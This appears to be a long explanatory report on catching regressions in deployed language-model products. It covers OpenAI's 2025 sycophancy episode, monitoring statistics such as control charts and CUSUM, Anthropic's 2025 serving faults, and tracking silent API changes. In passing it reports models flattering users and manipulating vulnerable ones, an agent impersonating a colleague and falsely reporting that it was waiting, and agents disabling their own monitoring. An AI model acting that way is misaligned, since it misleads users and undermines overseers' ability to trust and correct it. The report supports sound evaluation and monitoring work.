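The update was a retrained model, not a prompt edit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that part of the training involves rating the model's responses and making the higher-rated kinds more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

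| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | They didn't cover sycophancy broadly or deeply enough |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the release | They dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
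| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |

No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

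Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidate versions on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

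The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had a concern specific enough to test.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test only compares versions, so even a perfect metric would not have shown whether the existing version was acceptable.

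### A precise answer to the wrong question

Suppose a user's rating *M* depends on how useful an answer is, *U*, and how much it agrees with the user, *F*. If the weights are *a* and *b*, the test estimates

Δ*M* = *a*Δ*U* + *b*Δ*F*

where Δ means the change from the old version to the new one. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, an update that lowers usefulness by 2 points and raises agreement by 5 will raise the rating by 1 point. Adding users makes the estimate of that 1-point gain more precise, but it will never reveal the 2-point loss.

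There is good evidence that people reward agreement. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

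The researchers made the sycophantic version with a system prompt alone, so a test of a prompt edit can have the same problem. If the invented shop's assistant agreed with every complaint, customers might rate it highly until they didn't get the refunds it had led them to expect.

OpenAI's test was also not an independent check on HH's training. The company had trained HH partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same ratings as a metric. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore tend to do well in the test.

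The return rate is also ambiguous, because people may come back to a chatbot that helps them or to one they have become attached to. In a summary of its research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab reports that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use causes harm, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it is a reason not to count every extra visit as a benefit.

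### Would a longer or more detailed test have helped?

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which suggests that a longer test might have caught the problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. About 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to a model that the researchers had adjusted either to seek a personal relationship with the user or to avoid one. Relationship-seeking is related to sycophancy but not identical to it. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

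A short test would therefore have exaggerated the appeal of these versions, but they would still have won a four-week test. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users kept rating the sycophantic model as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one. A longer test of HH with the same metrics would probably have had the same winner. The public also needed only two days to notice the problem. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential.

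A longer test can reveal slower harms if someone measures them. By the end of the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic model reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

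An average can also hide harm to a minority. If 98% of users become 1 point happier and 2% become 20 points less happy, the average still rises by 0.58 points. Breaking the results down by type of user would reveal this loss only if the harmed users gave lower ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easily manipulated, the models learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. The manipulated users gave good ratings, so a breakdown of the ratings would have made the harm look like an improvement.

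It is unclear how far this applies to HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But these cases span much more than the few days when HH was in use, so they can't show what that version did. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that had been the rate under the old version, an A/B test would have needed about 34,000 users per version to detect a doubling, by the rule in the previous section. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Sycophancy may also cause milder harm to many people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its effects were not concentrated among users with weak social ties or high trust in AI.

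An A/B test collects data only on users, so it misses harm to other people, such as a partner whom the user confronts on the chatbot's advice. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic model's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. However, in another experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the model did not increase how much users blamed the other person in a conflict. Harm to non-users is plausible in the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI says the update fuelled anger, but no one has measured it. There is more evidence that the test failed because of the choice of metric.

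### Expert judgement against measured preference

OpenAI released HH because it trusted user signals over its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) writes that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to "let their automated evals and A/B tests overrule those vibe checks".

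But the testers' doubts look more reliable in hindsight than they would have at the time. Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously harmful, and that testers object to 80% of the harmful updates and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 40 harmful and 285 harmless ones, so only about 12% of their objections would be right. If they had a veto, the company would block about seven harmless updates for each harmful one. These percentages are invented, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much weight the testers' doubts deserved without knowing how often they objected to updates that turned out well.

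Experts also have their own tastes. The team that objected to HH had earlier helped make ChatGPT sound like a warm, empathetic friend. And OpenAI had released GG in March, so hands-on testers had either missed that version's sycophancy or failed to stop it. A/B tests at least record the reactions of ordinary users, who may not share the preferences of a small group of experts.

Turning testers' objections into guardrail metrics is better than giving testers a veto. If testers say that a model praises users too much, a grader can count excessive praise in the A/B test's conversations. The makers of the mental-health chatbot Ash rejected their "Conversational brevity" prompt this way, and OpenAI could have done the same with HH during its A/B test.

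Guardrail metrics cover only the harms that someone has thought of, so a company still needs people who try the model and notice unexpected problems. In the invented example, the testers' objection raises the chance that an update is harmful from 5% to 12%. That increase easily justifies delaying the release for a few days to measure what the testers noticed, but it doesn't justify cancelling the update.

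### What OpenAI changed and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was indirect or subjective and the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report from August 2025, gives the clearest evidence of improvement. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's main chat model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy in A/B tests too, as the April case suggested it should. In early tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

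These figures have two weaknesses. OpenAI reports how much sycophancy fell in live use but not the starting rate, so readers can't tell how much remained. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If a similar grader produced the published results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises, much as HH had learned to win thumbs-up ratings.

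Outside tests are encouraging but address a slightly different question. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental-health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

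The pressure to please users continued. After complaints that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them protested that its successor was cold.

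OpenAI faced the opposite situation under its new rules in August 2026, when an update looked bad in an offline evaluation but good in live use. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's safety policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. An online experiment showed no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it.

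That decision is easier to defend than the release of HH, because the online experiment measured harmful responses instead of approval, and the simulated conversations were much harder than ordinary use. But OpenAI doesn't give the experiment's size or a confidence interval, so it may have been too small to detect an increase in harmful responses. The decision also fits poorly with the company's promise to block launches on indirect evidence even when A/B results look good.

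The motive behind the earlier sycophancy is now disputed in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued the company on 14 October 2026. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI attributes the earlier sycophancy to a mistake in training and testing.

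### Do users have to agree to be tested?

Companies rarely ask users before putting them in an A/B test. The best-known dispute about this began with a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from their feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

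Defenders of unannounced tests point out that a company can release either version to everyone without asking, so testing on a few people first exposes fewer users to harm. HH fits this argument, since its A/B test reached a small number of users and its full release reached hundreds of millions. Telling people about a test can also distort the results, since some may try to get around the test, as some Google developers did in the trial of a customised model.

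This defence is weaker when the company already suspects that a version may be harmful, or when the users are vulnerable. Ash's users came to it for mental-health support, and some were given the sycophantic prompt for about two days before the company rejected it. A sensible rule is to test without individual notice only if the team would be comfortable releasing either version to everyone. The shop could test shorter delivery answers this way, but a chatbot company that wants to know whether a more affectionate version makes people dependent should ask for volunteers.

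OpenAI's proposed opt-in testing phase would address consent, but volunteers may be keener or more experienced than typical users, so their reactions may not show how everyone else would respond.

People also complain about undisclosed tests of prices and plans. In April 2026, Anthropic ran a test on about 2% of new sign-ups but changed its website and documentation for everyone. The changes prompted Willison's *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (2026). Anthropic called the public changes a mistake and reversed them, but Willison noted that the test still seemed to be running out of public view.

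## How does monitoring detect a regression after release?

Once every customer has the new version, there is no control group left, so the team has to compare the product's current results with its earlier ones. Other things may have changed between the two periods, such as customers' questions, the model provider's service or the graders, so when the team notices that results have become worse, it still has to work out why.

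### What a team can watch

In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, asked practitioners what makes monitoring hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, reports that some said it is often unclear what to monitor. Most teams need several signals, because each one misses failures that another can show.

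| Signal | Failures it can show | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and response times | Crashes, timeouts, output in a format the software rejects | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Cost and length | Loops, repeated tool calls, sudden changes in style | Wrong answers of the usual length |
| Retries, undone edits, complaints | Answers that people find useless or annoying | Errors that people believe, and people who leave without complaining |
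| Samples scored by graders | Wrong or incomplete answers | Rare faults, and anything the grader doesn't check |
| Records of agents' steps | The point where a task went wrong, actions outside the task | Mistakes that nothing in the record contradicts |

Errors and response times are the easiest signals to collect because servers record them automatically. But if the invented shop's assistant promises a refund that the customer can't have, the server records a normal response time and no error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) therefore recommends also tracking the length of answers, how similar they are in meaning to earlier ones, and customer satisfaction. Length and similarity can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. For example, the 60-word limit would set off a length alarm on its first day because it was meant to shorten answers.

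Users' reactions are closer to what matters, but they are hard to interpret. A programmer who undoes a coding agent's edit may have found a bug or had a better idea. One workshop participant told NIST that people mostly ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. A biased signal can still help detect a change. If one in 20 unhappy customers complains, and that share stays the same, twice as many complaints mean about twice as many unhappy customers. But the share can change, for example after a news story about the product.

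Graders can look for wrong answers directly, but usually only in a sample. If they score 2,000 of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will appear in the sample about once every five days. A simple rule can check every conversation for faults that the team can describe precisely, such as an answer containing another customer's address.

The record of an agent's steps can reveal a failure even when every step appears to work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An alarm for software errors probably wouldn't have gone off. Teams should store these records where agents can't change them, because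 agents have weakened their own monitoring. OpenAI disclosed such a case in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### When a worse day becomes an alarm

Suppose that 10% of the shop's conversations normally fail and that graders score 2,000 a day. The measured failure rate will vary from day to day by chance, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) ≈ 0.67 percentage points. The team needs a rule for deciding when a rise is too large to attribute to chance.

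Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats detecting a regression as change-point detection. The team chooses a score, estimates how it normally behaves, and raises an alarm when the evidence of a change passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay in detecting a real fault but produces more false alarms.

The simplest such rule is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s for manufacturing. It plots each day's result between two limits, usually three standard errors above and below normal. The shop's limits would be about 8% and 12%. A fault that raises the failure rate by 3 points, to 13%, has about a 90% chance of pushing the first day's result above the upper limit.

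A 1-point rise is only 1.5 standard errors, so a single day's result will usually stay within the limits. On average, the chart would take about two weeks to raise an alarm. Averaging several days helps, because the standard error of an average over *d* days is smaller by a factor of √*d*. The expected rise reaches three standard errors after

*d* ≈ 9*p*(1 − *p*) / (*nδ*²)

days, where *p* is the normal failure rate, *n* is the number of conversations scored each day and *δ* is the rise. For a 1-point rise this gives 0.81 / (2,000 × 0.01²) ≈ 4 days. At that point there is only about an even chance that the measured average is above the limit, so some faults of this size will take longer to find.

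The team also doesn't know when a fault began, so it can't know which days to average. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this problem by adding up small daily excesses:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the day's difference from normal, in standard errors, and *k* is a small allowance subtracted every day. If *k* is 0.5 and yesterday's sum was 1.2, a rate 1.5 standard errors above normal today makes the new sum 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.2. While nothing is wrong, the allowance keeps bringing the sum back towards zero. After a fault begins, the sum tends to climb until it passes a threshold, *h*, and raises an alarm.

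The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets *k* to half the size of the shift the team wants to catch. According to the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a CUSUM with this *k* detects a shift of that size faster, on average, than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. With the common settings *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a CUSUM would detect the shop's 1-point rise in about six days on average, less than half the time the simple chart needs.

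These calculations assume that chance is the only source of daily variation. Real rates also change with weekends, sales and delivery problems, so limits based on the formula would produce too many false alarms. A team can instead set its threshold using periods when nothing changed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms in unchanged conversations below a fixed rate, and never adjusts it on conversations with a known fault. The shop could do the same with several past weeks. However, those weeks may already contain an unnoticed fault, which would then count as normal. Establishing a baseline was one of the gaps that participants described to NIST. The team also has to build a new baseline after any release that deliberately changes the score.

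### A fault in one part of the traffic

Many faults affect only some customers. Suppose an edit raises the assistant's failure rate by 3 percentage points, but only in conversations about returns, which are 5% of the total. The overall failure rate then rises only from 10% to 10.15%.

| Fault | What the team watches | Rise in one day, in standard errors | Days until the expected rise reaches three standard errors |
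|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points for everyone | Overall rate | 4.5 | Under 1 |
| 1 point for everyone | Overall rate | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 points in 5% of traffic | Overall rate | 0.22 | 180 |
| 3 points in 5% of traffic | The affected 5% | 1.0 | 9 |

In practice, the shop would never find this fault in its overall rate, because ordinary changes in customers' questions would move that rate by more than 0.15 points many times in 180 days. The shop would find it 20 times as fast by tracking returns conversations separately. Using the overall rate dilutes the effect 20-fold, which multiplies the delay by 20², or 400, while tracking only returns leaves a twentieth as many conversations to score, which multiplies the delay by only 20.

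The nine-day figure assumes that the team knows when the fault began. A CUSUM works without that information and takes only slightly longer. The software company SigmaXL gives an average delay of 10.38 observations for a shift of one standard error at the common settings.

The shop could detect a regression even sooner if it scored more conversations about returns. About 1,000 customers a day ask about returns, but the general sample includes only 100 of them. If the shop scored all 1,000, a 3-point rise would reach three standard errors in one day. The 900 extra scores would cost $9 to $45 a day at Commey's rough rates.

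*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same dilution in an experiment that simulated a mild loss of quality in one topic, on one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the loss at any of three sampling rates, while separate monitors for each topic detected it at all three. Li's system scores every answer with a cheap grader and only a sample with an expensive one. It detected such losses for roughly a third of the cost of using the expensive grader on every answer.

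A team can monitor only the slices it has thought to define. In *AURA*, Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026) at Disney had graders read 96,801 sessions from a streaming service's recommendation system for $321, about a third of a cent per session. Agents then looked for groups of sessions that might share a problem, such as children's profiles in one region receiving promotions for horror films. Any group found this way needs a second check on new data.

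### The price of watching many slices

Every extra chart adds false alarms. With limits at three standard errors, a chart gives one false alarm in about 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. For a single daily rate, that is about one a year. If the shop watches 20 slices, it will get one about every 18 days. If it tracks ten measures for each slice, or 200 charts in all, it will get one about every two days. The staff will soon stop investigating alarms, and may then ignore a real one.

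To get back to one false alarm a year across 200 independent charts, the shop would have to widen the limits to about 4.35 standard errors. The fault in the returns conversations would then take 19 days to reach the limit instead of nine, which is still far better than 180 days.

A cheaper solution is to treat the first alarm as a reason to collect more evidence. If the chart for returns crosses the narrower limit, the shop can score all 1,000 returns conversations the next day. A false alarm will usually disappear, while a real 3-point rise will probably still be visible. The team can also monitor only the slices where a failure would be serious or where it has recently changed something.

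Checking too often causes false alarms, just as watching too many slices does. Li tested the common practice of rerunning an ordinary significance test on the latest results whenever a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In the tests with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. Li's monitor instead uses the betting method from A/B testing, which allows constant checking. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners still haven't settled how often to check.

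### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains in unusual detail why the faults were hard to find.

| Fault | What it did | Requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | From 4 September |
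| Output corruption, from 25 August | Sometimes favoured tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (share not published) | 2 September |
| Compiler fault, from late August | Sometimes dropped the most likely token | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 (share not published) | 4 to 12 September |

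Engineers exposed the compiler fault while trying to fix a rounding problem. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, which must all arrive at the same most likely next token. In December 2024, engineers found that rounding differences sometimes made that token disappear, and they added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug in a fast method for finding likely tokens. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

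Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and small canary releases had not caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may notice and correct its own syntax error, so a test that scores only the finished program will miss the problem. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

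Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis too. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. The rules protect users, so weakening them would have drawbacks. Participants in the NIST workshops described the same conflict between privacy and monitoring.

Overlapping faults produced contradictory reports, as with the Claude Code complaints of 2026. The routing error added to the contradictions because a user whose request went to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

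The routing error may have gone unnoticed for so long because it affected few requests at first. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose they failed 20 percentage points more often. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points, about as much as in the shop's returns example. With 16% affected, it would rise by 3.2 points. The share of misrouted requests began to grow on 29 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Tracking the failure rate separately for each type of server might have revealed the problem weeks earlier.

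Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which is easy to run but would have caught only the output corruption. Users' reports remained important throughout, and in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for helping to isolate the faults.

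### Finding the cause

Participants in the NIST workshops said teams often have no clear plan for what to do after an alarm. A team can start with the change log, a dated list of every change. It should include prompt edits, model versions, settings, tools and help pages, as well as changes that seem unrelated to quality, such as the one Anthropic made on 29 August. The team has to look back further than the day of the alarm, because a small fault may have begun a week or more before. A CUSUM gives a rough date for the start of the fault, since the sum usually begins its final climb from zero at about that time.

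A change made around the time failures began to rise is only a possible cause. The next step is to compare failure rates across versions, models and types of server during the same period. If the shop has kept some customers on the old prompt and their failure rate has risen just as much, the new prompt is probably not the cause. This group has to be fairly large to be useful. With only 100 scored conversations a day on the old prompt, even a 3-point difference would take more than a week to detect.

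The team can then rerun recorded conversations under both versions, but the comparison will be misleading if it includes only failures. Suppose both versions fail half the time on certain borderline questions. If the team collects the conversations that failed under the new version and reruns them on the old one, half will pass, and the old version will look better although the two are equally good. The team can avoid this error by rerunning both versions several times on a mix of conversations that passed and failed.

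Rerunning a case also requires a full record of what the model received, including the help pages and tool results. Even with that record, some faults won't reappear. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model as a precaution.

In a pipeline, the team works backwards from the bad reply. If the composer stated the wrong refund period, the team checks whether the composer received the right help page, then whether the search query was sensible, and so on until it finds the earliest wrong output. The team can test this by correcting that output and rerunning the later steps. If that fixes the reply, the team has found a step where a repair would work.

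A team tracing a failure back to its cause can easily stop too soon. In 37 of 88 failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues placed the first error earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier, because different parts of a system often run on different machines. The team can reconnect these logs by giving each customer request one identifier and attaching it to every model call and tool call.

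### When the product has stayed the same

A new version of the grader, or an edit to its scoring prompt, can lower the score even if the product hasn't become worse. At Disney, graders marked 19.5% of sessions on one streaming service as bad and 4.1% on another. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing these rates, because the two services used different grading prompts and the team revised one of the prompts partway through.

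The safest course is to keep the grader the same for the whole comparison, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. But a company that rents its grader may not control when it changes. Li's solution is to have the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, mixed in with its normal work. Because the answers and the human scores stay the same, a growing gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from the grader.

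Li tested this method on two real changes to the grader. When a newer Gemini model replaced the old grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. The new grader was more lenient by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to hide an equally large drop in the product's quality. After a change to a stricter scoring prompt, the method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and the product in the other 10. On a second set of data, it was correct in all 240 runs.

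Li's method can miss a regression if the product and the grader get worse at about the same time, because its rule attributes the alarm to the grader. The team should therefore rescore recent answers with a trusted grader before dismissing the alarm. The method also depends on human scores, and practitioners told NIST that they often lack good reference data.

The failure rate can also change because customers ask about different things. Suppose 20% of the shop's conversations are about returns, and the assistant fails in 30% of these but only 5% of the others. The overall failure rate is 10%. If returns grow to 32% of conversations after Christmas, the overall rate rises to 13%, even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. Such shifts may be common, since misbehaviour rates at OpenAI often varied more during the life of one model than between models.

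Replaying the latest requests through both versions shows whether the new version is worse or customers are asking harder questions. If the old version also fails 13% of the requests, the questions are harder. The alarm was still worth investigating because more customers are getting bad answers, but going back to the old version won't help them.

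## Can customers tell when a provider has changed a model?

Developers can replay requests through the old version only if it still exists. A developer who rents a model sends requests to a provider's servers through an interface called an API. The provider can change the model's weights or the servers without changing the model's name. During Anthropic's three faults of 2025, for example, customers used the same model names throughout.

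### What a version name fixes

A general name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should always lead to the same version, and using one is called pinning. But answers also depend on hidden instructions, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware, all of which can change while the dated name stays the same.

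In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied the "system fingerprint", a label that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses under six model names, always sending the same prompt from the same account with the same settings. The number of different fingerprints ranged from 37 for one dated version of GPT-4o to 223 for the GPT-4.1 alias. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name.

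A new fingerprint may indicate only a different kind of server, not a changed model. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and customers can't use it to confirm that nothing important has changed. OpenAI has also left it out of its newer interface.

### How an update broke a tuned prompt in 2023

Developers often tune a prompt for one model, so a silent update can force them to rewrite it, as *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) points out. The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compares the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In March, telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the same instruction made almost no difference (51.0% without it, 51.1% with it),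 because the model skipped the steps and just answered, which shortened its average response from 638 characters to 4.

The study became famous for a more dramatic result in its first version, which tested only primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", both usually without checking for divisors. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study had not shown a loss of capability.

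Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, which produced the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. Even the revised result may overstate the March version's ability. It recognised about 70% of the composites, but a model that checked only the last digit would have done nearly as well, because about two-thirds of composites in the sampled range end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out such shortcuts.

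The coding results had a similar problem. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests unedited fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put extra text around the code. With that text removed, about 70% of the June programs passed, which was better than in March. But a product that ran the output directly would still have broken.

The study shows what can happen to a developer who uses an alias or has to move to a newer version. It doesn't show that a pinned version changed, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate dated names.

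### Tracking a model with the letter "x"

A full benchmark is too expensive to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check that uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some providers return these on request.

The customer sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, partly because of rounding, so the customer repeats the request and averages the values for each token. After collecting a second set later, the customer calculates the average difference between the two:

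*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later sets, and *n* is the number of tokens that appeared in either set. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their averages move from −1.20 to −1.45 and from −2.30 to −2.10. Then *S* = (0.25 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.225.

A permutation test shows whether 0.225 is more than ordinary variation. It pools the requests from both periods, then repeatedly divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates *S*. If the model hasn't changed, the period a request came from doesn't matter, so random groups should often differ as much as the real ones. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give a difference of 0.225 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

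An uninformative prompt is enough because further training usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even for unrelated inputs.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small models, using ten requests for each side of a comparison. The score in the table is roughly the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy shows a larger difference than comparing the original with itself, so guessing would score 0.5.

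| Method | Score (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so it is unclear which is more accurate overall, but their costs differ greatly. At GPT-4.1's prices, the $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new requests takes ten hours.

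### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A shift of 1.0 means a token's probability changes by a factor of about 2.7, so the survey would have missed many smaller changes.

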